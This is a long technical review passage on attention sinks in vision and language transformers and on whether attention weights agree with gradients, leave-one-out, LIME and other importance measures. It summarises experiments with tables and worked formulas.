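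| ε | δ | V | Greatest possible length of the sink's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 |

In the last row the bound is useless, since no value is longer than 10. The bound constrains the length of the sink's value only when the sink gets more than half the weight from every query. If the sink gets less, its value could be long and still cancel against the others, leaving a small output. The bound also assumes a small output, which a heatmap doesn't show, so one cannot use it to infer a short value from a large weight.

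Fesser and colleagues identify a broadcast sink by checking that its value has an ordinary length and that the head's outputs at different positions are nearly multiples of one vector. They measure the second property with the stable rank, which is 1 if all the outputs lie along a single line and higher if they point in several directions. Broadcasting preserves the differences between positions if every query gives the sink exactly the same weight, because the head then adds the same vector everywhere.

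### Training networks to do nothing or to broadcast

Fesser and colleagues trained small networks on two artificial tasks to see whether each computation would produce a sink. In the do-nothing task, the input was a sequence of 32 vectors, all random except the first, which was a special token. For some queries, the right answer was the input unchanged, so the network's single head had to add nothing. For the others, the right answer was zero, so the head had to cancel the input.

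Queries that needed no change put 99.3% of their weight on the first token, while other queries put 1.2% on it. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary value vectors. The researchers then intervened on the value and the weight separately.

| Intervention | Error | Change in output where the head should do nothing | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
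| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Replace it with an ordinary value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Redistribute the weight on the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

The third row shows that the large weight could produce a large change if the sink had anything to contribute. The last row shows that the head needs the sink even though it contributes nothing, because without it the same queries have to attend to ordinary positions. In a separate version of the task, sinks still formed, though more slowly, when only a tenth of the tokens needed no contribution from the head. They also formed when the task required the head to reduce its contribution without removing it completely.

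In the broadcast task, a two-layer network had to find the input vector that scored highest along a fixed direction, wherever it was in the sequence, and add a rotated copy of it to every position. On average, this source vector's position received 93% of the attention weight in the first layer and 97% in the second. Setting the value at that position to zero raised the error from 0.05 to 4.4 in the first layer and to 3.1 in the second, while zeroing the value at an ordinary position barely changed the error.

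Both layers therefore had sinks that the network needed, but only one of them carried the vector to be broadcast. Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value with the source's value from another input, then compared the output with the correct output for the other input's source. The swap cut the error against this new target from 1.91 to 0.23 in the second layer, but only to 1.87 in the first. Inserting an ordinary value from the other input in the second layer made the match slightly worse than making no change. So even among sinks with substantial values, neither the weight nor the damage from deleting the value shows what the sink transmits.

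### Sinks in vision transformers

The pretrained networks that Fesser and colleagues analysed were all vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can gather information from the whole image. Most also have an extra token that summarises the image. In the networks analysed, this summary token was the main sink in early layers, and ordinary patches were the main sinks in later layers.

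In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer from Meta, the sinks formed two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, as expected of do-nothing sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and produced outputs with a stable rank close to 1, as expected of broadcast sinks. The same two clusters appeared in other vision transformers.

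Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the network's final vectors for the patches. For do-nothing sinks, setting the sink's value to zero or replacing it with the same head's sink value from another image had little effect. Inserting an ordinary value or removing the weight on the sink changed the final vectors much more. For broadcast sinks, both setting the value to zero and removing the weight changed the final vectors substantially.

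However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The tested heads therefore seem to broadcast largely the same vector for every image, unlike in the artificial task, where the vector depended on the input. A patch could receive large weights from across the image and affect the result while contributing little information about that image.

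### First-token sinks and dormant heads in language models

In language models, the evidence on first-token sinks mostly supports the do-nothing account. Gu and colleagues measured unusually short first-token values in Llama 3 8B, and Fu and colleagues found values close to zero in several models with ordinary softmax attention. Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value to zero and report a negligible loss of performance. Barbero and colleagues found that removing the beginning-of-text marker ruined the performance of some of their models. The do-nothing account predicts that a model needs the first position but not its value, which fits these last two results, although they come from different models.

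The causal mask also limits the information such a sink could pass to later tokens. The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so if it is always the same marker, its value in a given head is the same for every text. Gu and colleagues note that sinks can also form on later full stops and line breaks. Those positions can hold information about the preceding words, so the findings for the first token don't necessarily apply to them.

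A head is dormant if it puts nearly all its weight on a do-nothing sink for most inputs. Fu and colleagues cite work by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2025) in which setting the output of more than a quarter of a model's heads to zero left its accuracy intact. This is stronger evidence that the heads do little than a large weight on the first token would be, because it tests how removing them affects the result. Some of those heads may still matter on some inputs, since accuracy on a set of tasks can stay the same while individual predictions change.

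Fu and colleagues estimate how active a head is by averaging 1 − aᵢₛ over many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that a fixed group of heads scored high and many others stayed low. In models they trained themselves, this imbalance grew during training. The estimate is only reliable if the sink's value is close to zero, so it would count a head that broadcasts a long vector from the sink as inactive.

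Fu and colleagues regard dormant heads as wasted capacity, whereas Barbero and colleagues regard them as a way to avoid mixing too much information between tokens. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters with a penalty for using heads unevenly, and report that performance improved. This suggests that at least some of the inactivity is unnecessary at that size. It doesn't refute Barbero and colleagues, whose argument applies most strongly to much larger models and longer texts.

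### What gates and registers do to sinks

Newer models have other ways to reduce a head's output. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, adds a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax, so the weights on the actual tokens can add up to less than 1. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, has a gate that computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector and multiplies the head's output by it. Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in either model. Interpreting a heatmap of Qwen3-Next therefore also requires the gate values, since a head can spread its weights evenly and still write almost nothing.

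Gating had a less clear-cut effect in a vision transformer. Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of one network and counted the heads with a sink on 1,984 images. Some versions had a gate. Others had a separate route for shared information, which pooled all the positions into one vector and added it back to each position, and a training penalty that discouraged attention from doing the same thing.

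| Version | Do-nothing sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Accuracy on image labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Shared route and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate, shared route and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate eliminated the few do-nothing sinks but greatly increased the number of broadcast sinks, though these still involved only about 1% of the 368 heads counted. The network with the fewest broadcast sinks was also the least accurate, so fewer sinks don't mean a better network. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two versions with the penalty also started from different settings. The drop in do-nothing sinks depends on a lenient counting rule that required only 90% of the queries to put at least half their weight on the sink. Under a rule that covered every query, the ordinary network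 had almost no do-nothing sinks to begin with. The increase in broadcast sinks appeared under every rule tested.

The shared route also showed that a sink can disappear while the network continues the computation behind it. When the researchers added the route to the network for the broadcast task, attention still carried the source vector, and one position in the second layer received 0.91 of the weight. The penalty reduced this weight to 0.06 at a similar error, and the network still broadcast the same information even though the heatmap no longer showed it.

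Registers are extra tokens, added to the input of a vision transformer, that correspond to no part of the image. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, they received nearly all the weight that had gone to sinks among the patches and the summary token. Most of these register sinks had short value vectors, but a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and broadcast them. The registers had therefore moved both kinds of sink, not removed them.

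*One Token Is Enough* adds a similar extra token to diffusion language models. Every position can attend to this token, but it can attend only to itself. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the token raised accuracy on an easy science test from 65.5% to 68.2%, while a gate lowered it to 53.0%. In a smaller model, the token worked about equally well at the beginning and at the end of the text. This supports the view that a sink needs to be visible and stable, and that the first position matters in ordinary language models mainly because of the causal mask.

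### Using a sink to carry information

A sink that normally carries no information about a text can be made to carry some. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed the mask in one layer so that the beginning-of-text marker could attend to the whole prompt. Every other token kept its usual mask, and the model needed no further training. Later layers and later tokens could then use the marker's information about the prompt.

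In four models that process both images and text, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than when the model was asked to reason step by step. The gains are small relative to the variation in the results (standard deviations were about a point), but all four models improved. Zhu and colleagues also report that the marker then received less weight and the words of the prompt received more. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in training, where heads stopped using the extra key once its value vector was long enough to affect the output.

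The experiment shows that later layers can use information placed in a sink, but not that unmodified models store information there. A fixed first marker can't hold information about the prompt, because the causal mask keeps it from attending to later tokens. Zhu and colleagues cite other recent work suggesting that sinks can carry global information and influence what a model generates.

### What a sink reveals about a preference

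A sink is a preference by the definition used for heads in general, because the head reproducibly gives one position higher scores than others across many inputs. A routing claim that names the first position is therefore easy to support. It would be a mistake to name the word at that position instead, or to assume that the head puts weight on the word because it contains something useful.

The effect of that preference has to be measured separately. A short transformed value suggests that the head is doing nothing, while one of ordinary length suggests that it might be broadcasting. Replacing the value with one from another input then tests whether the broadcast vector depends on the input.

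People who make heatmaps sometimes leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to make patterns among the words visible. This is a reasonable way to find which words get the most weight, but it hides the size of the head's output. If a head puts 0.99 of its weight on a sink that adds nothing to the output and 0.009 on "Paris", the rescaled map shows 0.9 on "Paris", although the head's output is only a hundredth of what a weight of 0.9 would produce.

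## Whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance

Testing whether a prediction depended on a word requires a measure of the word's importance other than its attention weight. In 2019, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two such measures, and Serrano and Smith deleted weights until the predicted class changed. Both studies found only weak agreement between weight and importance.

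### Gradients, leave-one-out and rank correlation

*Gradient importance* is the rate at which the output changes with small changes to a word's input vector. *Leave-one-out importance* is the change in the output when one removes the word and reruns the model. Suppose that after "Paris is in" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.10 without "Paris", to 0.88 without "is" and to 0.80 without "in", so the leave-one-out importances are 0.80, 0.02 and 0.10.

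These numbers have a different scale from attention weights, so researchers usually compare the order in which the two measures rank the words. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, checks every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, lies between −1 and 1 and is close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. In the example, the attention weights rank the words "Paris", "is", "in", and leave-one-out ranks them "Paris", "in", "is". Two of the three pairs of words are in the same order in both rankings, so τ is 0.33, even though both measures put "Paris" first. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

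### Jain and Wallace's correlations

Jain and Wallace used twelve tasks. Seven were classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, finding drug side effects in tweets and recognising diabetes in hospital notes. Four were question-answering tasks, and one involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For every test text, they calculated both kinds of importance and correlated each with the attention weights. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradient measures how the output responds to a word when those weights don't change.

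Their main networks used a recurrent encoder to turn words into vectors before applying attention. For comparison, they trained networks with an encoder that processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information from the other words. The table gives the average τ for some of the tasks.

| Task | Weights and gradients, recurrent | Weights and leave-one-out, recurrent | Weights and gradients, no mixing |
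|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

With the recurrent encoder, attention weights and gradients rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order for negative SST sentences and 54% for baseball posts. Chance would give 50%. With an encoder that doesn't mix information between words, the figures rise to about 85% and 83%.

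Statistical significance is a poor guide to how strongly the measures agree, because a weak correlation is easier to detect in a longer text. The correlation was significant for practically every negative IMDB review but for only 59% of negative SST sentences, although the average τ was slightly lower for the reviews. The reviews average 179 words and the sentences 19.

### Why the encoder makes such a difference

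Both kinds of network use the same attention mechanism on the same tasks, so the low correlations cannot be due to attention alone or to Kendall's τ. They point to the mixing of words before attention is applied, and the arithmetic shows why. With the weights held fixed, a small change to word t changes the output in proportion to

Σₛ aₛ × (effect of word t on the vector at position s)

where the effect counts only the part of the change that the final layer responds to. Without mixing, word t affects only its own vector. A single term remains, and the gradient contains the word's attention weight aₜ as a factor. With a recurrent encoder, the word "waste" can affect the vectors at many positions, so its importance depends on the weights at all of them. The heatmap colours "waste" by the weight at one position.

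When nothing has mixed the words before attention, each word's weight is directly linked to the output. The high correlations without mixing are therefore partly a result of the network's design, and don't show that simple networks are better at attending to important words. Correlations between weights and leave-one-out were also higher without mixing, by about 0.375 on average, because removing a word from a weighted average removes it in proportion to its weight. The simple networks classified texts about as well as the recurrent ones but were markedly worse at answering questions, so choosing a simpler network isn't always a practical way to avoid the problem.

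### Deleting weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used a test that is easier for attention weights to pass. They left the text unchanged, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and reran only the final layer. This measures the importance of the vector at a position, including any information the encoder has mixed in from other words, so that mixing doesn't count against the weights. They trained 24 models, using six designs on each of four datasets. In one dataset, the task was to sort questions into ten topics. In the other three, it was to sort reviews by rating.

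Deleting the largest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than deleting one chosen at random. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the largest weight exceeded the other by 0.4.

They also checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, 8 to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, changed class when the largest weight was deleted but not when a random one was. The reverse was much rarer. In 84 to 90% of texts, neither deletion changed the class, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. One likely reason is that several sentences of a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic.

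The researchers then deleted weights one at a time, starting with the largest, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. For comparison, they also deleted weights in random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight. They left out texts for which no amount of deletion changed the class.

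Deleting attention weights from largest to smallest usually changed a model's decision after fewer deletions than deleting them in random order, but it often took many more deletions than gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed words, gradient order needed fewer deletions than attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Some recurrent models attended to hundreds of words, and their decisions often didn't change until a large share of the weights had been deleted. An explanation that lists hundreds of words would be of little use even if it were correct. In models without a mixing encoder, far fewer deletions were enough to change the decision, and attention order did about as well as gradient order or better.

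The largest weight seems to be a better guide to importance than the rest of the ranking. In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the position with the largest weight changed the class more often than deleting the one with the highest gradient, so gradient order must have gained most of its advantage on texts that needed several deletions. The best single position to delete was the one with the highest product of weight and gradient. Deleting it changed the class more often than deleting the position with the largest weight in all 24 models. This product measures how much a position contributes to the output in the direction that supports the decision, so the result agrees with the transformer experiments in which measures that included the value vectors beat raw weights.

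The comparison with gradients is somewhat harsh on attention, because gradients distinguish vectors that support the predicted class from vectors that oppose it. Attention weights cannot do this because they are never negative. Deleting in order of attention can therefore remove a heavily weighted sentence that supports another class, which strengthens the decision that the deletions are meant to change. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could instead ask whether large weights identify vectors that push towards any class. The stricter test is still reasonable for the usual use of heatmaps, because someone reading a heatmap cannot see which class a highlighted vector supports.

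### Whether gradients and leave-one-out are good yardsticks

Jain and Wallace themselves warn against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. Leave-one-out can miss redundant evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "waste", and either would be enough for a negative label, removing one changes the prediction little, so both words get a low importance. Similarly, removing a passage from a prompt may make no difference if it states a fact the language model learned in training, such as that Paris is in France. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods for tracing a response to parts of the prompt and found them unfaithful in such cases.

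Jain and Wallace reply that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. On average, their correlation was more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than that between attention and gradients. The task of judging whether one sentence follows from another was an exception. The reply is partly convincing, but gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, so some agreement between them is to be expected.

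Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, cite two studies by Neely and colleagues (2021 and 2022) that compared explanation methods on networks including a recurrent one and DistilBERT. The methods correlated poorly, particularly in complex settings, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is not a test of quality unless a proper ground truth exists. By this argument, the correlation between attention weights and gradients can't prove whether attention is a good or bad explanation. However, leave-one-out directly measures whether the prediction would have been different without a word, which is one thing it can mean to say that the word explains the prediction. Where attention weights disagree with leave-one-out, they are a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

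Another objection is that Kendall's τ counts a pair of unimportant words as much as a pair that includes the most important one. If two measures agree on the top word of a text with n words but rank the others independently, the expected τ is only 2/n, which is 0.10 for a text of 20 words and 0.01 for a review of 179. The τ of 0.08 for baseball posts could therefore occur even if the most important word always had the highest attention weight.

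Jain and Wallace reply that noise among unimportant words should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and the correlations in the networks without mixing, but these were much higher. This is good evidence that noise alone does not explain the low correlations, but it doesn't show whether attention identifies the few words that matter most. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement could be strong for the top words only, and that how high a correlation should be is subjective. The deletion tests give more direct evidence about the top words. In those tests, the largest weight was better than a random choice but seldom decisive.

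According to Lopardo and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter somewhat agreed with Jain and Wallace's correlation results and the set-up behind them, but criticized their other experiment, which replaced the networks' attention weights.

### What gradients and LIME compute in a one-layer model

Lopardo and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They studied a classifier with one attention layer and several heads, in which a final linear layer reads the heads' outputs at a special classification token. For this model, one can write out what each explanation method computes. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector at position t is

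aₜ [ W_Vᵀ w + (w · (vₜ − v̄)) W_Kᵀ q / √d ]

where w holds the weights of the final layer, v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the values, and q is the query at the classification token. The first term describes what happens because the word's value changes, and the second what happens because its key changes and the attention weights shift. Holding the weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, would remove the second term.

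The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, which helps explain why weights and gradients correlate. If a word's value is close to the average, the second term nearly vanishes, leaving aₜ times a vector that is the same for every word. Ranking such words by gradient length would then give the same order as ranking them by attention weight. But the gradient also depends on w, which doesn't affect the attention weights, and with several heads the gradients can partly cancel. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold in deeper models.

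They also analysed LIME, a widely used method that tests a model on many damaged copies of a text. In each copy, LIME replaces a random set of words with an "unknown" token. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance. For a word that occurs once in a long text, and again with one head, the coefficient is approximately

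(3/2) w · (aₜ vₜ − aₜ′ vₜ′)

where aₜ′ and vₜ′ are the weight and value that the "unknown" token would have at that position in a text made up of such tokens. LIME therefore measures the word's contribution in the direction the final layer reads, minus the contribution of its replacement.

| Attention weight aₜ | w · vₜ | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

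Three words with the same attention weight can thus count for the prediction, against it, or not at all, if the replacement contributes nothing. In one review from the study, every method rated "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and a version of the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it counted against a positive label. Only attention ranked "popular" highest, both when averaged over the heads and when taken from the head with the largest weight.

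Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. This is hard to dispute in their model, because the weights leave out quantities that the output depends on. LIME also has a weakness, since the LIME formula gives a word a coefficient near zero if the "unknown" token contributes about as much as the word does.

The theory covers one layer without feed-forward parts and assumes a long text with no repeated words, although the LIME formula also fitted texts with repetitions well. The researchers report only one small check on a deeper model, a classifier with six layers and six heads. They compared LIME's coefficients with the average attention in the first layer on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42 with the signed coefficients and 0.67 with their absolute values. One review can't establish how strong the relationship is in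 general, and attention has mixed information from different words less at the first layer than at later ones.

### Learning how far to trust each head

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute for a language model with a long prompt, since every passage requires another run. It is still a standard that researchers try to match with faster methods. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), for example, studies how many runs are needed to approximate the leave-one-out values of all passages at once. Attention weights are attractive here because the model computes them anyway.

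The usual shortcut is to average the weights over all heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that this average predicts the effect of removing text well for some models and very badly for others. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The score of a source s, which can be a word or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Suppose one head puts 0.5 on sentence A and 0.1 on sentence B, while another puts 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. A plain average favours B, at 0.5 compared with 0.3. If the second head's weights turn out to be unrelated to the response and its coefficient is 0, the score favours A.

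AT2 learns the coefficients from interventions. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers removed about half of the sources at random, 32 times, and recorded how probable the original response remained each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources predicted these probabilities as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. Removing many sources at a time also helps with redundancy, because some removals take out both "awful" and "waste".

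The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose sources included its own intermediate reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random sources. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a method that runs dozens of removals for every new response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

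In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, and answered 21 yards. A head in layer 19 put large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads put large weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The useful heads, those with large coefficients, were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models.

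AT2 is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what a response depends on. But using that information requires coefficients that indicate which heads to trust, which are learned from thousands of interventions and don't appear in a heatmap. Each coefficient is also a single number, used for all texts, that has to summarise everything that happens after the weight, including what the head copies and what later layers do with it. The comparison with gradients may slightly favour attention, because the researchers removed a source by preventing every head from attending to it, which blocks the connections that the weights describe.

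On questions that required combining two passages from a larger set, the researchers kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they selected passages by average attention. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to images, using the average weight that each head puts on part of an image to predict the effect of removing that part.

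### Comparisons from 2026

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report a much more negative result in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which investigates whether an open model can help explain a closed one. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about a passage, removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. They could read attention weights in only five of the models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a linear function of the other.

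| Quantity in one model | Quantity in another model | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Average attention | 0.904 |
| Leave-one-out effects | Leave-one-out effects | 0.451 |
| Average attention | Leave-one-out effects | 0.002 |

Different models attended to nearly the same sentences, but their attention weights had almost no linear relationship with how much removing each sentence changed another model's answer. Part of the gap arises because these leave-one-out effects also differ between models, but that can't be the whole reason, since the two models' effects still had an r² of 0.451 with each other.

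A more serious complication is that Chlenski and colleagues compared attention with signed effects, which are positive if a sentence supports one answer and negative if it supports the other. If two sentences have equally large effects in opposite directions and both get large weights, the weights correctly identify both as influential but can't be used to predict which answer each supports. Comparing attention with the size of the effects, within one model, would be a fairer test of whether large weights identify influential sentences. The near-zero figure does show that average attention gives practically no information about which answer a sentence supports.

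The study also found that the result depends on how the heads and layers are combined. The r² between average attention and attention rollout, which traces weights back through the layers, was at most 0.054. A claim that a transformer's attention agrees or disagrees with another measure of importance is therefore incomplete without the method used to combine the heads and layers.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention and gradients within the same model, and compared each with chance. They kept the 20% of a text's tokens that a method ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive, "gorgeous seductive" 0.72 and an empty text 0.50. The full text scores 0.28 above the empty text and the two words score 0.22 above it, so they preserve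 79% of the prediction. The researchers then calculated a win rate, the percentage of 50 random selections of the same size that the method's selection beat. A method that ranks tokens at random would score about 50%.

One study ran seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. On short film-review sentences, attention beat gradients in all seven models, but its win rates were only 45 to 68%. Attention did worse than chance in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gradients did worse than chance in 14, often because they favoured function words at the start of a sentence. Jain and Wallace had used gradients as a standard for judging attention, but in these models gradients were often the less faithful of the two.

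The result could also depend on how the researchers removed tokens. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86% when they deleted the other tokens, but 43% when they replaced them with words from other texts. Neither figure is clearly right, because deletion leaves an unnaturally short text and replacement can introduce misleading words. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, both methods gave about 77%, which is stronger evidence that its attention weights identified tokens the prediction relied on.

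Basu and Chakraborty also had people's choices of the words that justified the correct answer on that task. In the three models they checked, they detected no correlation between a method's win rate and how much its top tokens overlapped with the human choices. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak relationship, but a heatmap's resemblance to a human explanation did not usefully indicate whether it was faithful.

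## Whether different weights could have given the same prediction

Agreement between attention weights and other measures of importance is only indirect evidence about what a prediction depended on. Jain and Wallace also tested this more directly by replacing the attention weights, keeping the text and every word's vector the same, and checking whether the prediction changed. They reasoned that if very different weights would have led to the same prediction, the original weights can't explain that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter directed most of their reply at this argument.

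### Shuffling the weights

Both studies used recurrent networks in which only a final layer follows the weighted average of the word vectors, so researchers can change the weights and rerun just that layer. For each test text, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output.

They measured the change by the *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

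TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of class i before and after the change. The distance is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability both before and after. With two classes, it is the size of the change in the probability of either one.

For the scathing film review whose heatmap highlights "waste", the network put the probability of a positive label at 0.01, and shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on the predictions for many other texts, including some in which one word had a large weight. The texts with one large weight matter most, because shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any network.

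Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions a great deal for these notes, but not for notes without the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, so the predicted probability of diabetes falls when those words get little weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that it was also hard to shuffle the weights without changing the outputs for questions about CNN articles, where there are many possible answers.

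### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles show what typically happens. Jain and Wallace then searched for an extreme case, a set of weights as different as possible from the original that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ / mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ / mₜ),  where mₜ = (αₜ + βₜ) / 2

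Each half of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares one set of attention weights with the average of the two sets. The JSD is 0 if the sets are identical. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, if no word has weight in both sets.

The search adjusted the weights step by step to increase the JSD, with a heavy penalty if the TVD exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up to a large TVD. The search could also look for several alternatives at once, favouring ones that differed from each other.

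For the film review, the search found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and still give a positive label a probability of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that someone shown the second heatmap would think "was" was responsible for the prediction, and that the two words can't both be responsible. For many texts, the search reached a JSD close to the maximum. This was only slightly harder when the original weights put a large weight on a single word. The positive diabetes cases were again the exception, since different weights usually changed the prediction.

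### Why such alternatives exist

For a classifier with two classes, the final layer in effect assigns each word vector a number gₜ, which is negative if the vector supports a negative label. The prediction depends only on the weighted sum of these numbers:

probability of a positive label = σ(Σₜ αₜ gₜ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. A set of weights for a film review of average length consists of 179 numbers, which have to satisfy two conditions to give exactly the same output: they must add up to 1, and their weighted sum must equal the original one. Each condition removes one dimension, leaving a 177-dimensional set of weights with the same prediction. (If all the gₜ were equal, the second condition would hold automatically and every set of weights would do.) The softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so one can move at least a little way from the original weights in any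 of these directions before a weight becomes negative.

A made-up review of three words, "awful, dull film", shows how far apart the alternatives can be.

| Word | gₜ | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | −4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| dull | −2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both sets of weights give a weighted sum of −2 and a probability of 0.12, so the TVD between the predictions is 0. The JSD between the sets of weights is 0.42, because "dull" has most of the weight in the first set and none in the second. The three weights only have to add up to 1 and give a weighted sum of −2, so they can still vary along one dimension. Any amount of weight can move from "dull" to the other two words, divided equally between them, without changing the prediction.

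The alternatives would be much more limited if "dull" were the only word with any evidence. Suppose its gₜ is −2.5 and the others are 0. A sum of −2 then requires a weight of exactly 0.8 on "dull", so only the remaining 0.2 can be redistributed among the other words. The largest possible JSD is 0.04. This is probably what happens in the diabetes notes, where a few words supply most of the evidence for a positive label.

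The tolerance of 0.01 also makes the search easier when the network is confident. The original probability for the scathing review was 0.01, so the search could accept any probability up to 0.02, or any weighted sum below about −3.9. It could therefore make the evidence against the film much stronger and stay within the tolerance.

### Alternative weights in a transformer head

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked when the weights of a transformer head are *identifiable*, meaning that the head's output determines them uniquely. For a head with weights aⱼ and transformed values uⱼ, a different set of weights, aⱼ + δⱼ, gives exactly the same output if

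Σⱼ δⱼ uⱼ = 0,  Σⱼ δⱼ = 0,  and every aⱼ + δⱼ ≥ 0

Each head in BERT computes values with 64 entries, so its transformed values span at most 64 dimensions, although the residual stream has many more. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors are linear combinations of others. The changes to the weights must also add up to zero, which removes one more dimension, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 dimensions of possible changes and one of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. Softmax weights are positive, so small enough changes keep them positive and also satisfy the last condition.

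This result is stronger than the one for the film review because the alternatives preserve the head's entire output vector, and so everything that later layers compute from it. However, the proof doesn't show that the alternatives look different on a heatmap. Weights can't be negative, so a change that lowers a weight already close to zero has to be tiny. If a head puts 0.99 of its weight on a sink, all of its alternatives may therefore closely resemble the original.

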